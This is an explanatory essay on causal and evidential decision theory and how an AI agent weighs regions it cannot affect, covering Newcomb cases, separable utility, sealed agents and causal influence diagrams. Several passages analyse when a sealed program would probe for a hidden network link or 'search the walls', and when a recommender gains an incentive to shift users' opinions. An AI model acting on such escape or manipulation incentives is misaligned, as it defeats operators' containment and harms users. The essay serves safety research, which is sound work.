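# Causal decision theory and the parts of the world an AI agent cannot affect

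## Causal and evidential choice, and what it means for a region to be out of reach

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, ought to choose between actions given its beliefs and goals. Under causal decision theory (CDT), which philosophers developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, the agent should choose the action with the best expected causal consequences. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world if the agent took it. The two theories recommend the same action in most everyday choices. They can differ when an action is a sign of something it does not cause, which may be in a part of the world the agent cannot affect at all. This matters for AI because an agent with nothing to gain in some part of the world has no motive to interfere there. If designers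 could ensure that an AI agent had nothing to gain outside its own workspace, they would have one less reason to fear what it might do outside.

### Expected utility and causal graphs

Under both rules, the agent maximises expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. Suppose passing is worth 10, the effort of studying lowers utility by 1, and studying raises the chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.9. Then the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and that of not studying is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The student's mistake was to treat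 the result as unaffected by his choice.

The phrase "the probability of passing if he studies" has two readings, though. It can mean how likely he is to pass given the news that he studied, or how likely he would be to pass if he were to study. The encyclopedia's example of the difference is a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will land heads too, but the first toss has no influence on the second.

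Causal graphs make the distinction exact. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y, and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who sees a low flame, and knows the igniter is working, can infer that the knob is on low and that the meat will come out rare. If the knob is on high and she forces the flame to low by some means that bypasses the gas, the meat still comes out rare, but the knob stays on high and the flame no longer carries information about it. To represent her intervention, one deletes the arrows pointing into the flame, sets the flame to its new value and leaves every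 other mechanism unchanged. The change can then affect only the variables reached by following arrows from the flame. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable, as opposed to observing it, is "do".

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two decision rules side by side in this notation. Let a be an action, o an outcome and u(o) its utility. An evidential agent picks the action with the highest value of

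Σₒ P(o | a) · u(o)

and a causal agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σₒ P(o | do(a)) · u(o).

Only the probability differs. The source of the difference shows up once there is a hidden state s, which may influence both the action and the outcome and which the action does not influence:

P(o | a) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) · P(s)

The evidential agent updates its belief about the hidden state based on the action it is about to take, while the causal agent does not. If the action is no evidence about the hidden state, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the two rules give the same result.

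David Lewis had stated the causal rule without graphs in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He used dependency hypotheses, each a full specification of how the things the agent cares about do and do not causally depend on its present actions. The agent gives each hypothesis K a probability P(K) and ranks each action a by Σ P(K) · u(K and a), using the same P(K) for every action. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, instead used statements of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen". Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces the differences among these versions to how much each author takes to be determinate about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, and gives conditions under which they agree. All these versions lead to the same choice in the examples that follow.

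### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the rules lead to different choices. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a version with a fallible predictor. There are two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one, and the agent may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who has been right in 99% of previous cases has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise it has left the box empty.

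For an evidential agent that values money in proportion to its amount, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. A causal agent assigns some probability p to the million being there, and uses the same p for both actions because nothing it does now can alter the contents. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both whatever p is.

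Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*; Everitt and his co-authors give 31.4% and 21.3% for a 2009 survey. One-boxers point out that agents who choose their way nearly always leave as millionaires, while two-boxers almost never do. Two-boxers reply that the set-up rewards irrational people, and that anyone standing in front of the boxes would be $1,000 better off taking both, whether or not the million is there.

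Other cases make the evidential rule look bad. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, and an agent deciding whether to pet a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant and cannot cause the infection, but it is a sign that the agent already has it. The evidential agent doesn't pet the kitten, apparently to avoid bad news about whether it is infected, which is already settled.

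MacDermott and colleagues explain that one can estimate the evidential probabilities by watching similar agents choose for themselves and noting how they fare. Estimating the causal probabilities would require an experiment that assigned actions to such agents at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. In that experiment, two-boxers would earn $1,000 more than one-boxers on average.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

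In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction. Lewis held that the prediction could happen before, during or after the agent's choice without changing the problem, as long as the agent has no influence on it.

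He added that the best way to predict someone is to put a replica of that person in a replica of the situation and see what it does. He allowed that the replica could be a pattern of bits in a computer. A program is easy to replicate, since anyone with its code can run it twice. MacDermott and his co-authors describe such a case, a dilemma in which each player can see that the other has identical source code.

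In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that it cannot influence. Each pair of payoffs below lists the agent's first and the twin's second.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a causal agent thinks its twin will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and defecting is worth 2q. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, so the agent defects. Its twin reasons the same way and also defects, so both get 0. An evidential agent that is certain its twin will make the same choice expects 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates.

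Cooperating can have the higher evidential value even if the match is imperfect. If the agent expects its twin to make the same choice with probability m, whichever choice that is, cooperating has an evidential value of 2m − 1 and defecting has a value of 2(1 − m), so cooperating has the higher value when m is above 0.75. With Lewis's sums of money, the threshold is only 0.5005, which a rather poor replica could meet.

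Functional decision theory (FDT) also leads to cooperation here, because an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, whereas a causal agent intervenes on its physical act (*Functional Decision Theory*, 2017).

### Regions the agent cannot affect

The agent cares about what happens in the twin's cell but cannot affect it. More generally, a region is any part of the world whose outcomes one can consider separately, and it is causally disconnected from an agent if its state does not causally depend on any action the agent can take. In a causal graph, this means that no chain of arrows leads from the agent's action to any variable in the region. The region may still affect the agent, and the agent may know a great deal about it and care enormously about it.

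The past is the most familiar example. Leaving aside time travel, an agent cannot influence anything that has already happened, though much of it has shaped the agent and its circumstances. Whether something is out of reach therefore depends on when the agent chooses. An agent that could train itself to be a one-boxer before the predictor made its forecast could influence what went into the opaque box, but it could not do so after the forecast.

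Distance, like time, can put a region out of reach if no signal can cross it soon enough. Nothing anyone does on Earth now can affect what happens on the Sun in the next eight minutes. On the largest scale, the expansion of space puts some regions permanently out of reach, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the limits. Light from the early universe has reached us from regions now as far as 46.4 billion light years away, but a signal that leaves Earth today can never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can observe are within our reach even in principle. We can never affect the rest, although they have affected us. If two places are more than 62.9 billion light years apart, neither can ever affect the other, however early the signal set out. Ord's figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which expansion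 keeps accelerating, and he warns that the limits might not hold if a substantially different model replaced it.

The remaining two kinds are human arrangements. Engineers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. They commonly divide the training into episodes, stretches of interaction whose reward they count separately, and reset the environment between episodes. Two episodes that run at the same time on separate machines have no contact while they run. A later episode is out of reach only if nothing carries over to it, including changes to the program itself. The reset undoes the agent's changes to its surroundings, but training also changes the program in response to what it did, and the changed program acts in the next episode.

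The outside world can also be out of an agent's reach because someone has sealed the agent off. A program might run on a machine with no network connection, or inside a simulated world, with its operators discarding everything it produces. People outside still affect the program, since they wrote its code, chose its data and can switch off the power, but if the seal is good, the program can't affect anything outside. Unlike the limit that the speed of light places on signals, though, this seal can fail through human error, such as a forgotten cable or an operator who reads the output.

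If a region can influence an agent, the agent can learn from it and be affected by what happens there, even if the agent cannot influence the region. Someone who hears that it rained last night doesn't water the garden today. She responds to the past without trying to change it, and a causal agent can use news from any region it cannot affect in the same way. The region may also contain somebody who predicts what the agent will do and arranges the agent's surroundings accordingly, as Newcomb's predictor does. If there is no influence in either direction, nobody in the region can reward or punish the agent.

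Even then the two sides may be correlated. Places 70 billion light years apart cannot affect each other, but an early enough event midway between them could have influenced both. Copies of one program will tend to act alike at any distance. Leslie (1991) imagined a double of himself in another half of the universe, who throws a stone whenever he does, and wrote that if he wanted a bird killed over there, "all I need do is throw a stone appropriately in my half". He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done. The correlation may give an evidential agent a reason to throw, but a causal agent gives the bird no weight in its decision. Under conditions on the causal agent's utility, a disconnected region provably has no effect on how it ranks actions.

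So far, "disconnected" has described the world itself. But an agent chooses using its model of the world, which can differ from the world. Everitt et al. distinguish an agent's environment model from the true distribution that generates what happens to the agent. For example, a program in a sealed room may have a working network cable it doesn't know about. It has no motive to use the cable, though its activity may leak out by accident. Another program may believe in a cable that doesn't exist, and waste effort or damage the room looking for it.

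What an agent tries to do therefore depends on whether the region is disconnected from it in the agent's own model. In Lewis's terms, the region is disconnected if its state is independent of the agent's actions under every dependency hypothesis to which the agent assigns a nonzero probability. This condition is strict, since even a tiny probability of a connection violates it. Suppose a program estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a hidden cable exists, and estimates that using it would secure something outside worth ten million units of utility. Trying the cable then has an expected gain of ten units, and a causal agent will try it if it expects to lose less than ten units in the attempt.

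## Why causal decision theory ignores what it cannot affect

An agent that follows causal decision theory may care more about a region it cannot affect than about anything else and still have no reason to do anything about it. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and holds only if the agent's utility has a certain form, the agent is certain that it cannot affect the region, and the value at stake there is finite.

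### The causalists' argument

Philosophers developed causal decision theory to repair the evidential rule. Lewis wrote that the evidential rule commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which an agent acts to get good news about things it cannot control. Gibbard and Harper distinguished two quantities an agent could maximise. The "value" of an act is how welcome the news of it would be, and its "utility" is how effectively it achieves the agent's goals. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, holds that agents should choose acts that "causally promote desirable outcomes", even if those acts are bad news.

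Causalists base their argument on the facts the agent cannot change. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agent cannot change the twin's choice, and defecting gives the agent a better outcome whatever the twin chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a result by Bacon (2022) that only causal agents maximise the expectation of actual value. Bacon takes that expectation to be the basic quantity that should guide action, but a one-boxer could reject this premise.

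The causal rule includes unreachable places in the sum. Brian Hedden, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, objects to the slogan that causal decision theory favours acts with good effects. On his account, the theory favours the act that would have the best outcome if the agent performed it, and an outcome can be a whole world, distant galaxies included. The galaxies cancel out only when the agent compares one act with another, just as the weight of a bowl cancels out when a cook compares two amounts of flour weighed in it.

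### Dependency hypotheses

Suppose a program runs on a sealed machine that draws its power from a nearby town. One of Lewis's dependency hypotheses is that the town will prosper and the power will stay on whatever the program does. Another is that the town will fail and the power will cut out whatever the program does. If the program is unsure whether the seal holds, it may also consider a third, that the town will prosper if the program sends a warning and fail if it doesn't. Exactly one hypothesis is true before the program acts, and the program's act has no influence on which one.

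Causal decision theory has to divide the possibilities into states that the agent's choice does not affect. The encyclopedia describes Newcomb's problem in terms of whether the prediction is right or wrong, but the agent's choice helps determine that. If the predictor foresaw one-boxing, the prediction is right if the agent takes one box and wrong if it takes both. If the agent gives "right" a probability of 0.99 for both actions, the expected values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, which are the evidential figures. Lewis avoided this problem by using only dependency hypotheses, which in this case concern what the predictor foresaw. The same restriction applies to remote regions. "My double throws a stone" is a suitable state because it is about the double alone, while "My distant double does whatever I do" is partly about the agent's own act.

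Events in a remote region may also be a matter of chance. Gibbard and Harper's formula assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome would follow each act, and Gallow shows that the formula can give bad advice when there isn't. Suppose someone charges $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both have probability zero. The formula then gives the bet a utility of zero, the same as declining it, and so permits an agent to accept a certain loss. In Lewis's version, each hypothesis instead specifies the chances of the outcomes, so the bet on a fair coin has an expected loss of $99.50. If a region is disconnected, each hypothesis gives events there the same chances whatever the agent does.

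Brian Skyrms made the separation more direct by using hypotheses that list the factors the agent cannot influence, so each hypothesis includes the state of any disconnected region. In a 1999 book, Joyce started from the probability that each possible world would have if the agent performed a given act. Gallow quotes him as holding that to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done". If no act would alter the region, its probabilities are the same under every act, so Joyce's version has the same consequence as the others.

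But much depends on how one understands "what would happen". Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Gibbard and Harper's theory agrees with evidential decision theory under a plausible interpretation. After all, people do say things like "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there". Causalists rule this reading out by holding fixed everything that the act does not influence, including the past, whether or not ordinary English always works that way. The argument below needs this assumption, because without it the state of a remote region could vary with the agent's act.

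### How the far term cancels

An example from the encyclopedia shows how utilities add. An agent wants health, which is worth 4 to it, and wisdom, which is worth 8. One act is equally likely to lead to health alone, wisdom alone, both or neither. Its expected utility is 6, whether we average over the four outcomes or add half of 4 to half of 8. Suppose that no act open to the agent could change its chance of wisdom. Wisdom would then add 4 to the expected utility of every act, so the agent would choose on the basis of health.

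The general derivation has the same structure. It starts from Lewis's formula for the expected utility of an action a:

U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(K and a)

Divide the agent's utility into a near term N, for everything within its reach, and a far term F, for the disconnected region. If utility is separable, meaning that it is a sum of one term for each region, then

u(K and a) = N(K, a) + F(K)

There is no a in the far term because, under any one hypothesis, the region is worth the same whatever the agent does. (Where a hypothesis gives only chances, F(K) is the average those chances imply.) Substituting this into the first formula gives

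U(a) = Σ P(K) · N(K, a) + Σ P(K) · F(K)

The second sum is the same number for every action, so it disappears when the agent compares action a with another action b:

U(a) − U(b) = Σ P(K) · [N(K, a) − N(K, b)]

The agent therefore ranks its actions as if it valued only what is near. The derivation relies on causal decision theory using the same P(K) for every action. An evidential agent would use P(K | a), so its second sum could differ between actions.

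Suppose the program in the sealed machine gets 1 unit of utility for each problem it solves and 1,000,000 units if the town prospers. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to the town prospering, and expects the power to stay on if the town prospers and cut out if the town fails. A long method solves 50 problems if the power stays on and none otherwise. A short method solves 20 problems before the power could fail. The program could also use the short method but solve one fewer problem so that it can write the town a message that nobody will receive.

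| | Town prospers (0.3) | Town fails (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long method | 1,000,050 | 0 | 300,015 |
| Short method | 1,000,020 | 20 | 300,020 |
| Short method and message | 1,000,019 | 19 | 300,019 |

Because the town adds 300,000 to every row, it doesn't affect the short method's lead of 5 problems over the long one. The program picks the short method, and would do so even if the town mattered a thousand times as much or if the program wanted the town to fail. The town can still affect the choice through the power supply. If the program came to think the town had an even chance of prospering, the long method would be worth 25 problems and the program would switch to it. But a program that placed no value on the town would also switch.

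### Utility that is not a sum

The derivation fails if the value of what an agent can affect depends on things it cannot affect. Suppose an agent wants a plant species to survive and doesn't care where. If a population on an unreachable island has a 0.9 chance of surviving, then saving the local plants, which would otherwise certainly die, raises the species' chance of survival by only 0.1. If the island population has no chance, saving the local plants raises it by 1. An agent deciding whether a rescue is worth the effort would therefore need to know about the island, even though it cannot help the plants there.

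Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the total amount of some good, both nearby and far away. The agent can have 4 units nearby for certain, or take an even chance of 9 units or none. If the far amount is 0, the sure thing has a utility of √4 = 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of (√9 + √0)/2 = 1.5, so the agent takes the sure thing. If the far amount is 100, the sure thing has a utility of √104, about 10.198, and the gamble has an expected utility of (√109 + √100)/2, about 10.220, so the agent gambles. The agent prefers the gamble whenever the far amount is above 6.125.

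The square root curve flattens as the total grows. If there is nothing elsewhere, ending up with no units would be very bad. With 100 units elsewhere, the curve is nearly straight over the range that matters, so the agent goes by the average number of near units. It prefers the gamble, which averages 4.5, to the sure thing, which gives 4. Without risk, this agent would always prefer more near goods to fewer, however much there was elsewhere.

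The far term drops out if utility is a sum of near and far terms, but a sum isn't necessary. For example, the utility −2^(−(near + far)) equals −2^(−near) × 2^(−far), so the far amount multiplies the utility of every action by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged. If the far amount is uncertain, however, this works only when the near results are statistically independent of it. A separable utility doesn't require this independence, as the example of the town and its power supply illustrates.

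Philosophers have debated separability for decades in population ethics, which asks how to compare populations of different people and different sizes. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, call a view non-separable if which of two additions to a population is better can depend on facts about the people who already exist. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, is non-separable. On this view, adding someone with a welfare of 10 improves a world whose average is 8 but worsens one whose average is 12. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, then whether it is good to have a child today depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. McMahan raised this dependence as an objection in 1981, and Parfit introduced the Egyptian example in 1984.

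Grill (2023), in *Sum of Averages*, tries to rescue averaging by adding up each generation's average welfare. The Egyptians then contribute a fixed amount that no present choice can alter, so it cancels out when options are compared. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this solves the problem only for people born at other times. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians of her own day, whom she could not reach or even know about. We would likewise have to consider the inhabitants of galaxies too distant to communicate with. Tarsney and colleagues find these consequences as implausible as the original one.

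They also show that summing averages can favour a change that makes everybody worse off. Suppose two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in one period and a third, with welfare 11, in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, for a total of 37. Now delay the birth of the person at 21 to the second period and take 1 unit of welfare from everyone. The averages become 30 and 15, and the total rises to 45. So if a designer made an agent's utility separable between regions by averaging welfare within each one, the agent would have a reason to move people across any boundary it could reach.

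Cancelling the far term only requires utility to be separable between what the agent can affect and what it can't. Separability between every pair of individuals is a stronger condition. Combined with a few other assumptions, such as that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, it leads to a family of additive views that includes total utilitarianism. Tarsney and colleagues do not claim that everyone who dislikes the Egyptian result must accept this stronger condition. Someone who objects to inequality within a community may reasonably think that the welfare of a child's neighbours matters when deciding whether to have the child, even if the neighbours would be unaffected.

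*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that when the population unaffected by our choices is large enough, many non-additive views come to agree with some additive view. It also argues that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice. Average utilitarianism, for example, converges to critical-level utilitarianism, under which a new life improves the world only by as much as its welfare exceeds a set level. Suppose there are a billion people we cannot affect, and their average welfare is 5. Adding one person at 7 raises the overall average by about 2 billionths, and adding three people at 6 raises it by about 3 billionths, so adding three is better. If the background average is 5.8 instead, the gains are about 1.2 and 0.6 billionths, so adding one is better. Doubling the number of people we cannot affect would not change either ranking, but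 their average welfare still influences the choice because it acts as the critical level.

A non-separable utility makes facts about the region relevant to what the agent does nearby, but it doesn't give the agent a motive to interfere with the region, since the agent still can't change anything there.

### Small chances of influence

The derivation also assumed that the region is disconnected under every hypothesis the agent takes seriously. The hidden cable, with its one-in-a-million chance of securing 10 million units, was worth trying if the agent had to give up fewer than 10 units. More generally, giving up c units for a probability p of securing V units is worthwhile if p × V is greater than c. The region's value made no difference while the agent was certain that the region was disconnected, but it now determines how small a chance is worth pursuing. If the agent must give up 1 unit,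 the chance has to exceed one in 10 million when V is 10 million, and one in 10 billion when V is 10 billion.

There is still a safety margin. If no choice between actions can change the expected far term by more than some amount d, an action that leads all the others by more than d on near goods remains the best. In the town example, the short method leads the message by 1 problem, and the town is worth 1,000,000, so the program would prefer to send the message if it estimates that doing so would raise the town's chance of prospering by more than one in a million. A designer could widen the margin by making the agent give up more near goods to attempt to affect the region, or by limiting how much the region can be worth to the agent. If the far term could vary by at most 1,000 units, a one-in-a-million chance would be worth at most a thousandth of a unit.

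Chances of doing good and harm can offset each other. If the program thought its message was as likely to ruin the town as to save it, and the two effects were equally large, the message would have no expected effect on the far term. The program would then have no reason to send it unless it could find out which effect was more likely.

Inspection can restore the incentive even when a blind attempt isn't worthwhile. Suppose that trying to use the hidden cable uses up 1,000 units, far more than a blind attempt is worth. If the agent can first check for the cable using 1 unit, it gives up the 1,000 only if the cable is there. The expected gain is then (10,000,000 − 1,000)/1,000,000 − 1, or about 9 units. So an agent that wouldn't blindly try to break out of its room might still search the walls.

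### Infinite value

If the far term is infinite, it no longer cancels. Suppose an unreachable region contains infinitely many good lives, each of which adds at least 1 unit to the agent's utility. The long method and the short method then both have infinite expected utility, and the agent cannot compare them by subtraction because infinity minus infinity is undefined. The formula therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer solving 20 problems to solving 15, or none.

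The same difficulty can arise without an infinite universe. Suppose the agent thinks the region is worth 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility contributes 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, even though the region is certain to be worth a finite amount.

In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a causal approach to this problem, which counts only what an act can change. One way to do this is to compare two actions under each hypothesis, leave out whatever they have in common, and then average the differences. In the town example, the short method solves 30 fewer problems than the long one if the town prospers and 20 more if it fails. The average difference is 0.3 × (−30) + 0.7 × 20 = 5 problems in favour of the short method, as before, and the infinite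 region does not enter the calculation.

Gibbard and Harper had also considered narrowing outcomes to causal consequences. According to the encyclopedia, the narrowed outcomes must still include everything relevant to the choice, such as the risk itself for an agent that dislikes risk. For the same reason, Bostrom's approach is most natural when utility is separable. An average utilitarian, for example, cannot tell whether a new life is an improvement from what that life adds alone.

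Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that under many ways of extending total utilitarianism and similar views to infinite worlds, if we can affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if only that part existed. They also point out that in some improbable but possible physical scenarios our actions would have infinite predictable effects, and they regard the resulting problems as unsolved. Counting only what an act can change doesn't help in these cases, because the infinite value is among the things the act might change. A one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite good has infinite expected value, so an agent who maximizes expected value would give up any finite near good for it. The agent would also have no preference between that chance and an even chance of the same infinite good, since both have infinite expected value.

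Philosophers also consider acausal influence. The essay *On infinite ethics* distinguishes causal from acausal ways of influencing infinitely many people, and Bostrom's causal approach excludes the acausal ones.

### Protection, ties and information

An agent that is certain it cannot affect a region has no reason to interfere with it, but also no reason to take precautions against harming it. Suppose the program could solve a 21st problem by running its processor harder, and that the cooling system, unknown to the program, discharges into the town's water. The program will run the processor harder, even though it values the town at a million units, because it is certain that nothing it does can affect the town. If it had thought there was a one-in-10,000 chance that the extra work would ruin the town, it would have expected to lose up to 100 units to gain 1, and would have held back.

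An agent may be indifferent to a region because it can't affect the region or because it doesn't value the region, and the difference matters if the agent later becomes able to affect it. If the program discovers a working link to the town, it will start trying to help if it values the town, or to do damage if it wants the town to fail. A program that places no value on the town won't help or harm it as an end in itself, but will take the town's power if that lets it solve one more problem.

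Causal decision theory recommends an option whose utility "equals or exceeds" that of every other option, in the words of the encyclopedia, so if several actions are equally good nearby, the agent may take any of them. Something other than the theory then has to break the tie, such as the order in which a program lists its options or a habit left over from its training. A program could break ties in favour of whatever would be good news about a distant copy of itself and still follow the causal rule. Even a tiny chance of an effect elsewhere can also break a tie. A program that writes text may have thousands of otherwise equally good wordings to choose from, and if it thinks that just one of them has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing some good elsewhere, it will choose that one.

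A causal agent can have reason to find out about a region it can't affect. If the program could learn in advance whether the town will prosper, it would use the long method if so and the short method if not. It would then expect to solve 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29 problems instead of 20, so it would give up as many as 9 problems for the information, whatever value it placed on the town. The agent with the square-root utility would also give up something to learn the far amount, even if the far region had no influence on it. If it thought amounts of 0 and 100 equally likely, knowing which was true would raise its expected utility from about 6.099 to 6.110. If utility is separable and the region's state has no bearing on near results, the information has no value to the agent.

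The encyclopedia credits Nielsen (2024) with showing that causal decision theory is the only decision theory that respects the value of information. For a sealed program, though, gathering information can put the seal at risk, because looking something up on an outside server sends that server a message. A telescope, by contrast, receives light from a distant galaxy without affecting the galaxy.

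## Designs that place the outside world beyond an AI's reach

The program in the sealed machine left the town alone because it was certain that nothing it did could affect the town. Designers can get the same result another way. An agent has a reason to shape some part of the world only if its actions affect that part and that part affects what the agent is trying to maximise. Cutting either link removes the reason, so an agent that can affect the outside world still gains nothing by doing so if nothing there can change its reward.

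### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers look for these links with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with decision nodes for the agent's choices and utility nodes for what it is trying to maximise. No arrows leave a utility node, and the arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses. People had long used influence diagrams to make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues used them to predict what a machine-learning system would do if it chose the best action for its objective.

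One example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and gets utility from her clicks. The posts directly influence her clicks, because some attract more clicks than others. They also influence her later opinions, which influence what she clicks on. Her original opinions influence both her later opinions and the model of her that the system consults when it chooses posts.

The system has an instrumental control incentive over her later opinions if influencing them is a means to more clicks. To make this exact, suppose the system makes its best choice, but her opinions end up as they would have been under some other choice d. Write X for her opinions, X(d) for the opinions she would have had under d, and U(X(d)) for the clicks the system would then get. The incentive exists if, for some d,

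E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U]

under every optimal policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing given what the agent observes.

Suppose a political post makes the user more partisan, and she then clicks on it with probability 0.6. If her opinions hadn't changed, she would have clicked on it with probability 0.3. She clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.4, whatever her opinions. The system shows the political post, which gives 0.6 expected clicks. If it showed the same post but she kept the opinions she would have had after an apolitical one, the expected clicks would be 0.3. Because the two figures differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive over her opinions. In this example, it would have chosen the apolitical post if the political one didn't change her opinions, since 0.4 is higher than 0.3.

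The probabilities are often unknown, but a diagram's arrows alone can rule out an incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the decision cannot affect it, and if no path leads from the variable to utility, changing the variable cannot affect utility. If there is a path through the variable, some choice of probabilities and utilities always produces an incentive, for instance one where each variable on the path copies the one before it.

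The user's later opinions are on such a path, but her original opinions are not. The system might get more clicks if her original opinions had been different, but it can't change what they were. An earlier definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), missed this distinction because it depended only on whether an agent would benefit from being able to set a variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. They give the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. Illness keeps some students away and lowers their results, but the lecturer has no influence over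 who falls ill. Similarly, the sealed program had no influence over the town.

The diagram has to show what causes what, not just which variables are correlated. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* compares pairs of diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy, and only the fully causal diagram in each pair gives the right incentives. The definition also assumes a causal agent, since it depends on what would happen if the agent decided differently. An evidential agent could prefer an action because of what it indicates about a variable that isn't on any path.

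A path in the diagram is weaker evidence of an incentive than a missing path is of its absence, because the test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A one-in-a-million chance of a hidden cable puts an arrow in the diagram just as a working cable would. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that if another player observes the agent's policy and responds to it, influence may travel along routes that the diagram doesn't show. He also extends the test to agents that make several decisions, checking each decision by treating the others as chance events. If no path runs from that decision through the variable to utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive over the variable at that decision, whatever it does at the others.

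### Side effects

An agent may change something a great deal without gaining anything from the change. Suppose the user would click on the political post with probability 0.6 whether or not it affected her opinions. The system would still show the post, and it would still make her more partisan by the same amount. But the change in her opinions would bring no extra clicks, so the system would no longer have an instrumental control incentive over them.

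Carey defines an impact incentive to cover such cases. An agent has an impact incentive over a variable, relative to some baseline policy, if every optimal policy can move the variable more than a set distance from where the baseline would have left it. If the baseline is to show apolitical posts, the system has an impact incentive over the user's opinions in both versions of the example. The graphical test is easier to meet than the one for instrumental control, because the variable and the utility must both be downstream of the decision but no path has to connect them.

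A designer who wants a user's opinions to stay the same could subtract a penalty from the system's utility for any change in them from a baseline. But her opinions would then affect utility, so the system would have an instrumental control incentive over them. It would try to keep them near the baseline, even against influences other than its own posts. Carey thinks this would be appropriate if, for example, the designer wanted the system to protect users from extremist content made by other people. If the designer is worried only about the system manipulating users, he recommends removing the incentive and letting their opinions drift. One way is to reward the system for the clicks it would have got from a user whose opinions it had not changed.

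Whether an effect counts as a side effect can depend on how one draws the diagram. Carey gives the example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, of a program that uses Q-learning. The program learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, the diagram has a path from its action through the next state of the world to the reward, so it may have an incentive to shape that state. If we treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the present state and the action, so the next state is a side effect. The program is the same in both diagrams, and any harm it does may be just as finely tuned to getting reward.

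### A sealed room and a short horizon

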